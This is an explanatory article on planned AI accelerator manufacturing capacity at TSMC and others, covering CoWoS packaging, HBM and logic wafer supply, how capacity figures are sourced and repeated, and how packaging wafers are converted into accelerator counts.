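# Planned AI accelerator manufacturing capacity and how much of it becomes chip supply

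## How accelerators are made and what a capacity figure states

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each package holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. The HBM supplies data fast enough to keep the logic dies running. Building an accelerator takes three scarce inputs: wafers from the most advanced logic factories, HBM, and advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into a working unit.

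Chipmakers, brokers and the trade press publish figures for how fast each of these inputs will grow, and forecasters use them to estimate how much AI computing the world will have. This is harder than it looks because hardly any of the published figures are counts of accelerators, and "capacity" can mean several different things.

### Who makes what

Most companies with their own accelerators, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design the chips but do not manufacture them. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates AI chip production and the inputs it uses, Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with help from Marvell and Alchip.

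The designs go to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The dominant one is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which sells no chips of its own. According to its annual report for 2025, TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, so accelerators compete for its factories with phone processors, car chips and many other products. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic. Samsung also runs leading-edge logic lines, and Intel is trying to win outside customers for its own, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes.

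HBM comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Packaging is even more concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share at roughly 90%. Contract assemblers such as ASE (with its subsidiary SPIL) and Amkor do most of the rest. In *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, Wang (2026) reported in July that the assemblers partnering with TSMC were adding packaging lines while TSMC's own capacity remained short.

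### One accelerator, from wafer to sale

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. TSMC builds many identical logic dies on it using one of its process nodes, the generations of chipmaking technology that it labels N5, N3, N2 and so on. Nodes with lower numbers are newer and pack transistors more densely. Nvidia's B200 and B300 use a variant of N5, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use N3. One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. Epoch AI assumes that between 50% and 85% of dies at these nodes pass testing, with a lower share for larger dies because they are more likely to contain a defect. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks.

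Meanwhile, memory makers stack DRAM dies (ordinary working-memory chips) to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging attaches the finished stacks, so designers buy them ahead to have them on hand when it begins. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI's central assumption is that HBM made up about half of the GPU-related portion.

A process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which TSMC introduced in 2012 and nearly all high-end accelerators now use, then joins the logic and memory. TSMC first makes interposers on a separate wafer. These are flat pieces that do no computing and carry only the fine wiring between the chips on top. TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* calls the method "chip-last" because the interposer is made before any chip is placed on it. Machines place the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer wafer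 and bond them to it through microscopic metal bumps, which is the "chip on wafer" part of the name. According to WikiChip, larger solder bumps are added next, then the wafer is cut into single units, and finally each unit is bonded to a substrate, a small board with the connections to the rest of the server.

CoWoS comes in three versions. CoWoS-S uses an interposer of solid silicon. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of wiring, and CoWoS-L adds small silicon bridges to such layers where the wiring must be densest, which allows larger packages. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the B200 and B300, needs CoWoS-L. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's older Hopper chips, TPUs, Trainium and AMD's accelerators use CoWoS-S. A line set up for one version can't necessarily make another, and a single CoWoS total doesn't show how much capacity there is for each.

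A CoWoS capacity figure is a number of interposer wafers, so a thousand CoWoS wafers and a thousand N3 wafers correspond to different numbers of accelerators. The number per CoWoS wafer depends on the size of the package, which TSMC measures in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. TSMC has made CoWoS-L packages of 3.5 reticles in volume since 2024, and it planned to start volume production at 5.5 reticles in 2026. Fewer of the larger packages fit on a wafer, so a packaging line that processes the same number of wafers as the year before can produce fewer accelerators, each of them more powerful.

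Failures at this stage are expensive because the logic dies and memory in a failed package are lost too, but they are rare. Epoch AI models the yield, the share of packages that work, at 95–99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat lower for CoWoS-L. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026) quotes a TSMC vice president who put the yield of the 5.5-reticle version above 98%. TSMC gave this figure for its own product at its own event, but it is within Epoch AI's range for CoWoS-S, the mature process.

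Packaging, final assembly and final testing together take about eight weeks. Nvidia and AMD then sell the finished accelerators, often through contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron that build them into servers, while Google and Amazon use theirs mainly in their own data centres. Epoch AI's dataset assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale and that the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale. A shorter analysis by Epoch AI sets the logic step at 16 weeks. Under either assumption, a packaging line that opens in November adds almost nothing to that year's sales.

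### Four things reported as capacity

Capacity is usually stated in wafers per month, the number a line can process in that time, but wafers come in more than one size. SEMI (2024), the industry's trade association, forecast world capacity of 33.7 million wafers per month for 2025, measured in 8-inch equivalents. TSMC's annual report gives a figure for the same year of more than 17 million 12-inch (300 mm) wafers per year. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so TSMC's total is about 3.2 million a month in SEMI's unit. That is roughly a tenth of the world figure, not the half you would get by comparing the two published numbers without conversion.

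A larger difficulty is that "capacity" in a headline may refer to money, to a plan, to machinery or to goods.

Money is the loosest of these measures. Manufacturing Dive reports that TSMC has raised its planned investment in the United States to $165 billion. The sum covers six wafer factories in Arizona and, according to the annual report, two packaging plants and a research centre, but it can't be converted into a number of wafers. On an earnings call, TSMC divided its 2026 capital budget into 70–80% for advanced process nodes, about 10% for specialty technologies, and 10–20% for "advanced packaging, testing, mask making, and others". Because the top of that last range is twice the bottom, and packaging is only one of the items in it, scaling packaging capacity up in line with TSMC's total spending is guesswork.

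A "planned" plant can be anything from an intention to a building without machines. TSMC's Arizona site includes most of these stages. The first factory there began volume production on a 4-nanometre process, part of the N5 family, in the fourth quarter of 2024. The second is a finished building; TSMC expected to move tools in during 2026 and reach high-volume production in the second half of 2027. Construction has started on the third. When Manufacturing Dive wrote, TSMC was still applying for permits for the fourth and for the site's first advanced packaging plant. Of the six factories TSMC planned for Arizona, one was making chips at that point.

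Nameplate capacity is the amount that installed equipment can process when fully used, and it is what most people mean when they quote wafers per month. Reports often call a future nameplate figure output. In July 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cited "market chatter" that CoWoS output would reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. It also reported that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide the tool orders among them and that delivery took at least seven to nine months. A machine ordered in August 2026 would therefore arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest, and would still need to be installed and tested. The figure may well prove correct, but when the article was published, part of it depended on machines that had not yet been ordered.

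Of the four, only shipped output consists of accelerators that a buyer can use. It is lower than nameplate capacity for several reasons. New lines take months to ramp from first output to full output. Some dies and packages fail. Lines can also be partly idle. Epoch AI could not assign all of 2025's CoWoS capacity to known customers, and it suspects that some of the remainder went unused while TSMC was expanding. Finished accelerators can also sit in inventory. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 show $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost.

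### Why a December rate is not a year's output

Most packaging figures give the monthly rate at the end of a year. CoWoS capacity has grown so fast that multiplying the December rate by twelve overstates the number of wafers processed that year. The error would be small if capacity were stable.

If the monthly rate rises steadily from A in one December to B in the next, the year's output is twelve times the average of the two, or 12 × (A + B) ÷ 2. When capacity doubles over the year, output is three-quarters of what a full year at the final December rate would produce. The share is lower if most of the new machines start up late in the year.

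Epoch AI puts the CoWoS rate at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Multiplying the midpoint of the later range by twelve gives 840,000 wafers for 2025, while averaging the two midpoints first gives about 645,000. Packaging precedes sale by about eight weeks, so the accelerators sold in 2025 were packaged in a twelve-month period that began about two months before the calendar year. Epoch AI estimates 580,000 to 625,000 wafers for that period. The simple multiplication therefore overstates the wafers available for 2025 sales by at least a third, before any allowance for yield.

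Growth also depends on whether it is measured from year-end rates or yearly averages. The monthly rate rose by 87% between the midpoints for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The average rate over the year slightly more than doubled, calculated the same way from an end-2023 level of 13,000 to 16,000. Much of the extra output in 2025 came from machines that TSMC had installed during 2024, since expansion late in one year mainly adds to growth in the next.

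### The smallest input sets the total

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory and packaging. Whichever of the three supports the fewest accelerators, after its own losses, sets the number that can be finished. This is the limiting input, and expanding either of the others does not increase output.

The quantities below are invented, in thousands of accelerators a year.

| Case | Logic allows | Memory allows | Packaging allows | Finished accelerators |
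|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Packaging doubles | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Memory grows by half instead | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling the number of packaging lines produces no additional accelerators, because memory is the limit. Increasing the memory supply by 50% raises output by only 25%, because packaging then becomes the limit.

Actual supply chains complicate this rule. Stocks can cover a shortage for a while, as Nvidia's stock of memory does. The amounts needed per accelerator also change with the design. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM where the older H100 had 80, so the same supply of memory is enough for far fewer B300s. The rule also applies to each designer separately. If one designer has memory for 100,000 accelerators and packaging for 50,000, and another has the reverse, together they have enough of both for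 150,000 but can build only 100,000 unless they trade. A similar mismatch occurred within packaging in mid-2025, when unused stock built up around CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L, the version that Blackwell needs, remained in short supply. Industry totals therefore give an upper bound on output, and how close the industry comes to it depends on how suppliers divide capacity among customers.

The input that limits production also changes over time. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that it was packaging at the start of 2025 and memory by the end of that year. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described simultaneous shortages of N3 wafers, N2 wafers and CoWoS. An expansion that seems likely to relieve the main shortage when a company announces it may reach full output in a year when another input is short. Judging any announced increase in capacity therefore requires estimating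 what share of it will become finished accelerators, and when.

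## Where capacity figures come from

TSMC does not publish its monthly CoWoS wafer capacity, as Epoch AI notes in explaining its own estimates. Every public total is therefore either an outsider's estimate or second-hand information from TSMC. Most outside estimates start from what TSMC discloses about its revenue, spending and building plans, and use assumptions to fill the gaps.

### What TSMC discloses

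Each quarter TSMC reports its revenue and the share of wafer revenue that came from each process node. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports revenue of $40.2 billion for the quarter. N3 accounted for 30% of wafer revenue, N5 for 33% and the new N2 for 3%. These are the firmest numbers an estimator can get because they record completed sales.

Spending is a less direct measure of capacity. On the same call, TSMC raised its capital budget for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from $52–56 billion in January. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed the increase to customers' demand for more capacity and to more expensive tools. Part of the increase therefore buys no extra machines, and TSMC did not say how much. It left the budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves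 capex unchanged* (2026), and would not give a figure for later years. *台积电法说会*, 张's report on the October earnings call, lists 2027 spending forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, compared with an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

Factory counts are public too. TSMC is building 13 plants for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and in October it spoke of five or six more overseas. The count combines logic and packaging plants, and plants vary in size. TSMC also adds capacity without new buildings by converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers and getting more wafers out of existing lines. In July it announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the planned total there to $265 billion. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market.

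Growth rates are the closest thing to a statement of packaging capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports that in May 2026 TSMC forecast CoWoS capacity growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Five years of 80% growth would multiply capacity by 18.9, but the resulting number of wafers depends heavily on the starting level. At that rate, 8,000 wafers a month in 2022 would become 151,000 in 2027, while 10,000 would become 189,000.

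Analysts have pressed TSMC for more detail. According to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 earnings call, the company declined to quantify its CoWoS plan for 2026. In July 2026 a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how much of the 10–20% of the budget that covers packaging, testing and mask making goes to packaging alone. Wei answered that TSMC moves money to whichever stage is short of tools and that testing machines were now among those in short supply, and the head of investor relations added, "That's too specific."

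### Wafer counts from revenue

The number of logic wafers TSMC sells can be estimated by dividing the revenue it reports by the average price of a wafer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on the inputs that accelerators use, relies on this calculation. TSMC's N3 revenue was $6.64 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 per N3 wafer, which gives about 332,000 wafers. It then divides by TSMC's share of world capacity, which it puts at 90%, to get a world total of about 369,000.

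TSMC publishes N3's share as a percentage of wafer revenue, which is smaller than total revenue. *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) put that share at 23% for that quarter, when total revenue was $33.1 billion and wafer revenue was about $29 billion. Taking 23% of total revenue would give $7.6 billion and 381,000 wafers, which is 15% too many. Rounding matters less, because half a percentage point of wafer revenue corresponds to about 7,000 wafers.

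The wafer price is a bigger problem because TSMC does not disclose it. Epoch AI considers $17,000 to $22,000 per wafer plausible, which implies an output of 302,000 to 391,000 wafers for the quarter. To check its central estimate, Epoch AI compared its 2025 counts with those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The last column below divides N3 revenue by SemiAnalysis's count to show the wafer price at which the two counts would match.

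| Quarter of 2025 | N3 revenue | Epoch AI, wafers | SemiAnalysis, wafers | Gap | Price at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's count is higher every time, which suggests that $20,000 was a little low for 2025. Over the whole year, the two counts would match at a price of about $21,600, which is within Epoch AI's range, but no single price closes all four gaps. Epoch AI says this is because the average price changes, since customers pay different amounts for different versions of N3 and get different terms depending on how much they commit to buy. In a quarter with more of the expensive wafers, using a fixed price wrongly counts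 the extra revenue as additional wafers.

Errors in SemiAnalysis's counts could produce the same pattern. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), the firm's article on the N3 shortage, was written for paying subscribers, so most readers can't check how the firm counts wafers. Both series are indirect estimates, and a gap of 4–13% is about as close as outsiders can expect to get.

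Dividing revenue by a fixed $20,000 per wafer distorts growth rates more than levels, because the wafer estimate grows exactly as fast as revenue. Revenue rose 64% between the first and fourth quarters of 2025, while SemiAnalysis's wafer counts rose 79%, so the method understated growth relative to those counts. When prices rise, the method overstates growth, and a 15% price increase looks like 15% more wafers. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) cites industry insiders who expected TSMC to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026.

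TechNode's article also provides a test of the method, because its supply-chain sources put N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. If wafers made up the same share of TSMC's revenue as in the third quarter of 2025, N3 revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $10.5 billion. That is equivalent to selling 175,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each, or 159,000 at $22,000. The article appeared in June, five weeks before TSMC reported its results for the quarter, so the sources can't have derived their figures from them. Capacity should be close to sales when customers want every wafer that TSMC can make.

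### Packaging capacity from buildings and tool orders

The same calculation isn't possible for CoWoS because TSMC doesn't report CoWoS revenue. It has said that advanced packaging of all kinds brought in slightly more than 10% of its revenue in 2025, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of its January 2026 earnings call. Ten percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 is $3.3 billion. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS wafer at $12,000 or $17,000, depending on the version, so that revenue would pay for a rough maximum of 65,000 to 92,000 wafers a month. Actual CoWoS output must have been lower, since the revenue also covers TSMC's other packaging processes. Epoch AI's capacity estimate for the quarter works out to about 59,000 wafers a month.

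For more precise figures, estimators depend on physical signs and on the companies that equip TSMC's plants. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026), the original of the July report on 200,000 wafers, reports that these companies could see the size of the new plants and the pace of construction, with crews working in shifts around the clock. Early in 2026 TSMC had also given its suppliers a forecast of the equipment it would need in 2027.

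Floor area only sets an upper limit, because a finished plant may stand half empty for a year. Tool orders are better evidence. A packaging line needs a certain number of each machine for every thousand wafers a month, so a supplier can convert an order into capacity. If a thousand wafers a month took ten bonding machines (an invented figure), an order for 200 machines would point to 20,000 more wafers a month. The estimate will be too low if TSMC is also buying from the supplier's competitors, and too high if some of the machines replace old ones or if larger packages take longer on each machine. A forecast of equipment needs is weaker evidence than an order, because TSMC can change the forecast before it orders anything.

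The resulting figures are round. *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a version of the story on the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网, attributes a series of figures to equipment makers: a little over 30,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2024, 70,000 in 2025, more than 130,000 by the end of 2026 and a target of about 200,000 for 2027. The equipment makers said the figures came from information TSMC had released. If so, the series is the closest the public gets to a CoWoS plan from TSMC, though the people who passed it on may have rounded the numbers or confused targets with installed capacity.

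Epoch AI bases its CoWoS estimate on reports of this kind, interpolating linearly between year-end rates from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DIGITIMES. The midpoint of its range for the end of 2025 is 70,000, the same as the equipment makers' figure, but this is weak confirmation because both figures may come from the same suppliers.

Comparing known demand with the estimated supply is more informative. Epoch AI uses chip sales and inventories to estimate how many CoWoS wafers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used together. In the first quarter of 2025, they used 99% of the supply in its central estimate and more than 100% in a sizeable share of its simulations. Usage cannot exceed total supply, so either the trade reports' capacity figures were too low at that point, or Epoch AI overstated the usage or misjudged its timing. Over the whole of 2025, the four designers used about 87% of the estimated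 supply, so the annual figures do not conflict.

### Brokers' tables

Investment bank analysts work from customer demand, adding up the CoWoS wafers they expect each chip designer to take in a year. One Morgan Stanley table totals 1,479,000 wafers for 2026, including 875,000 for Nvidia, 290,000 for Broadcom and 130,000 for AMD. According to a footnote, the estimates come from "our Asian supply chain checks" and not from the bank's analysts who cover US companies. Those analysts may therefore have a different estimate of how many chips Nvidia will build.

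The table also gives the bank's previous estimates for 2026. The bank raised its total by only 18,000 wafers, or about 1%, but cut Marvell's allocation from 37,000 to 17,000 and raised AMD's from 110,000 to 130,000. All 20,000 wafers cut from Marvell's allocation were ones the bank had earlier assigned to the contract assembler ASE/SPIL. In this revision at least, the total changed by a much smaller percentage than these allocations did, so a forecast for one small designer is far riskier to rely on than a forecast for the industry.

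The sum of customers' needs measures demand, which equals capacity only if packagers can meet it. Some capacity estimates overlook this condition. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that Mizuho Securities raised its estimate of TSMC's 2026 CoWoS capacity from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, arguing that TSMC would have to expand faster to meet its orders. Those orders give TSMC a reason to expand, but it can expand that quickly only if the machines arrive in time.

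Agreement between estimates is stronger evidence when they are based on different data. Epoch AI estimates from sales of finished chips that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024. JP Morgan, which does not publish its method, estimates 192,000. For AMD in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 55,000 wafers and JP Morgan 52,000. They differ more over Google. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers for TPUs in 2025, while JP Morgan's figure of 96,000 is for Broadcom and may also include chips for Meta. The comparison is not a fully independent check, because Epoch AI takes some of its assumptions about each chip from analysts' reports.

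### Memory supply from one maker's sales

HBM makers don't consistently report their HBM revenue, so outsiders have to infer the size of the market. Epoch AI does this by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's market share. The result depends on the share assumed. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for the last quarter of its 2025 financial year, which implies a total market of about $10 billion that quarter if Micron's share was 20%, or about $11 billion if it was 18%.

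The error is smaller for SK Hynix, which has a much larger share, but the estimate requires an extra step. Epoch AI multiplies SK Hynix's total DRAM revenue by the proportion that the company has said comes from HBM, which was about 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth.

The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, which makes the method partly circular. Counterpoint needs its own estimate of the market's size to calculate a maker's share, so dividing by that share largely recovers the estimate. Other sources give the annual totals some support. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to roughly the $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025 that Micron has stated, and Goldman Sachs separately estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than any single quarter.

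All of these figures are in dollars. Memory prices differ between generations of HBM and change over time, so 20% growth in dollars may mean less than 20% more memory. Epoch AI estimates how much of the supply each designer used by assuming a price per gigabyte for each generation.

### What the totals include

Two figures for CoWoS capacity can both be right and still differ widely if one covers only TSMC and the other covers the whole industry. In June 2026 TrendForce relayed an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for TSMC in 2026. Contract assemblers would add another 50,000 to 60,000, which could bring the industry total close to 200,000. To reach that total, TSMC and the assemblers would both have to finish near the top of their ranges, since the lower ends add up to only 170,000.

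The June figure covers the whole industry in 2026, while the July report of 200,000 wafers a month covers TSMC alone in 2027, so it does not confirm the June figure. Someone who combines them could credit TSMC with 60,000 wafers a month that other companies process.

Annual totals also depend on which processes are counted. In June 2025 the research arm of DIGITIMES forecast that world capacity would reach 1.3 million wafers in 2026. It classed 28% of this as "CoWoS-like", the industry's term for comparable processes, mostly at packagers other than TSMC. Without them the forecast is about 940,000 wafers.

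Figures for a single customer can also include wafers processed outside TSMC. According to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025), Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, of which TSMC would process about 510,000. The bank was forecasting demand, although the headline refers to supply. Estimates of Nvidia's chip production should use the total, while estimates of how busy TSMC's lines will be should use only the wafers TSMC processes.

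Not every CoWoS wafer goes into accelerators, either. Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 because AI agents were increasing demand for processors. If a growing part of CoWoS capacity goes to server processors, the same total will support fewer accelerators than it did in 2025.

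### Incentives and repetition

The few capacity figures TSMC publishes deserve the most weight, because TSMC knows its own capacity and answers to investors for what it tells them. It has good reasons to withhold the rest, which customers negotiating for scarce wafers and toolmakers bidding for orders could use to their advantage. TSMC's statements about growth also reach customers who fear running short and could turn to a competitor, and large percentages reassure them.

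Equipment suppliers learn about expansion before almost anyone else outside TSMC, but each sees mainly its own orders. A high industry forecast also makes their own prospects look better. They may have had another motive for talking in July 2026, when, according to 东方财富网, the wait for TSMC's orders had them worried about a price war and about delivering on time. Publicity about the size and urgency of the expansion could help them press for early orders. These motives don't make their figures wrong, but they are a reason to expect overestimates.

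Brokers can compare what many suppliers and customers tell them, and their clients notice when a forecast fails. But brokers can also have reasons to estimate capacity too high or too low. A high estimate supports the sales forecasts behind a recommendation to buy TSMC or Nvidia shares, while a low one supports a forecast that a shortage will raise prices. Any change in an estimate also benefits brokers by giving clients a reason to trade.

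The trade press benefits more from being early than from being exact, and much of what it publishes is second-hand. TrendForce's news service, for instance, is separate from the company's research team and collects reports from other outlets. Its article giving the estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers cites Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, which got the figure from unnamed institutional investors. The article also includes a forecast by TrendForce's own researchers that TSMC will expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027. A citation to "TrendForce" alone could refer to either figure.

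One rumour can look like several when different outlets repeat it. On 10 July 2026, the story about 200,000 wafers appeared in Chinese on DIGITIMES's site, in Chinese on 东方财富网 by way of the Cailianshe news agency, and in English under Chen's byline. All three articles relied on what the same suppliers had told DIGITIMES. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* also adds no new evidence, because it repeats a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026.

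Figures also change as sources repeat them. TechNode credits its range for N3 capacity to a Chinese site, Icsmart. Sohail's *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* gives only the top of that range, 175,000, and presents it as production rather than capacity. The equipment makers' story in July included an optimistic market view that CoWoS could reach 240,000 to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), citing TechNews, stated that "TSMC plans" to reach 260,000 by 2028. The two figures may have separate origins, but TSMC has published neither, and the later wording presents an outside estimate as a company plan.

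## Calculating accelerators from wafers per month

CoWoS capacity is measured in wafers. To convert it to accelerators, an estimator has to know how many packages fit on a wafer, how many of them work and how long they take to reach a buyer. The answers depend heavily on the chip, so 100,000 CoWoS wafers can become 2.7 million accelerators of one design or 0.9 million of another.

### The formulas

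Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the document behind its dataset on accelerator inputs, calculates in the opposite direction, from accelerators to the inputs they use:

Logic wafers = N × k ÷ (D × d × y)

CoWoS wafers = N ÷ (P × y)

HBM in gigabytes = N × G ÷ y

Epoch AI includes the number of logic dies per accelerator in its dies-per-wafer figure, while the first formula above keeps it as a separate term, k. The table defines the symbols and gives values for Nvidia's B200. D and P are calculated in the next part, and the other values come from Epoch AI's work or are consistent with it.

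| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| N | Working accelerators | – |
| k | Logic dies per accelerator | 2 |
| D | Logic dies that fit on a wafer | 62 |
| d | Die yield, the share of dies that pass testing | 60% |
| P | Packages that fit on a CoWoS wafer | 16 |
| y | Packaging yield, the share of packages that work | 95% |
| G | Gigabytes of HBM per accelerator | 192 |

Die yield appears only in the first formula because testing removes bad dies before packaging begins. Packaging yield appears in all three because the logic dies and memory in a failed package are lost. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, so it also multiplies the third result by a price per gigabyte.

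With these values, a million working B200s need about 57,000 logic wafers, 66,000 CoWoS wafers and 202 million gigabytes of HBM. At Epoch AI's central price of $15 per gigabyte for the B200's memory, the HBM costs about $3 billion.

The logic figure is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI considers die yields between 40% and 70% possible for the B200. The million accelerators need 85,000 logic wafers at a 40% yield and 49,000 at 70%.

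Rearranging the second formula gives N = CoWoS wafers × P × y, the number of accelerators that packaging allows. The other two formulas can be rearranged in the same way for logic and memory.

### How many fit on a wafer

A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is

D ≈ π × w² ÷ (4 × S) − π × w ÷ √(2 × S)

where w is the usable diameter of the wafer in millimetres and S is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

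Epoch AI excludes a 3 mm border, so the usable diameter w of a 300 mm wafer is 294 mm. Each of the B200's two logic dies measures about 800 mm². Subtracting the second term, 23.1, from the first, 84.9, gives about 62 dies per wafer, enough for 31 accelerators if every die works. At a die yield of 60%, a wafer has about 37 good dies, enough for 18 accelerators.

The approximation is unreliable for CoWoS packages, which are so large that the result depends on how the rectangular interposers line up on the wafer. Epoch AI instead estimates the interposer's dimensions from the parts it carries, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each memory stack, and calculates how many interposers fit on a wafer.

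TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found that the B200 has two logic dies close to the maximum printable size and eight HBM stacks. An 800 mm² die is roughly 26 by 31 mm, so two placed with their long sides together form a block of 31 by 52 mm. Four memory stacks along each 52 mm side add 22 mm to the block's width. Adding 2 mm to each dimension for clearance, which is a guess, gives an interposer of 55 by 54 mm. That is about 3.5 reticles, the size of CoWoS-L package that TSMC has made in volume since 2024.

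Sixteen rectangles of this size barely fit on the wafer in a regular grid. If the interposer were 2 mm longer on each side, about 14 would fit. The dies-per-wafer approximation gives fewer than 11, a serious underestimate.

Epoch AI's estimates fit 16 packages per wafer better than 11. Its B200 cost model assumes total shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. At 16 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, these need roughly 300,000 to 330,000 CoWoS wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers in 2025, which would leave some for the older Hopper chips if most of the Blackwell shipments came from that year's production. At 11 packages per wafer and the same yield, Blackwell alone would have needed at least 430,000 wafers, more than Nvidia's estimated total for the year.

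### A worked example for 2026

Suppose CoWoS capacity rose evenly from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, close to the figures equipment makers gave in July. Multiplying the December 2026 rate by twelve gives 1.56 million wafers, but the average rate over the year is 100,000 a month, so actual output for the year is 1.2 million.

Accelerators sold in 2026 enter packaging between early November 2025 and early November 2026, because eight weeks pass between packaging and sale. TSMC could process about 125,000 wafers in the last eight weeks of 2025, when capacity was still just below 70,000 a month. It could process another 968,000 in the first 44 weeks of 2026, for a total of 1.09 million.

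If every wafer carried B200s, the result would be 1.09 million × 16 × 0.95, or 16.6 million accelerators. Multiplying the December rate by twelve and ignoring yield would give 25 million.

The figure of 16.6 million B200s is not a forecast. Many other designs share TSMC's lines, and the memory for that many B200s would cost about $50 billion at $15 per gigabyte, well above the $35 billion that all buyers spent on HBM in 2025.

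The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Accelerators sold in 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 million | – |
| Twelve times the December rate, with no lag | 23.7 million | +43% |
| Even growth, but no lag | 18.2 million | +10% |
| No growth until July, then the same final rate | 14.0 million | −16% |
| Packaging yield of 80% | 14.0 million | −16% |
| Packaging yield of 98% | 17.1 million | +3% |
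| 14 packages per wafer | 14.5 million | −13% |
| Packages of 5.5 reticles, 9 per wafer | 9.3 million | −44% |

Package size affects the estimate most, slightly more than mistaking the December rate for the year's average. It is also easy to overlook, because news reports about capacity rarely mention which packages the wafers will carry. The timing of growth within the year matters about as much as a large change in yield. A forecaster who knows only the two December rates can't tell whether the new machines started up in March or September.

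### Choosing the lag

The eight weeks for packaging are also an assumption. Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 10 weeks, and across that range the number of wafers available for 2026 sales varies only between 1.07 and 1.12 million.

The logic lag is less settled. The methodology gives 10 weeks (with a range of 8 to 14), Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the dataset gives 12, and Epoch AI's shorter analysis gives 16.

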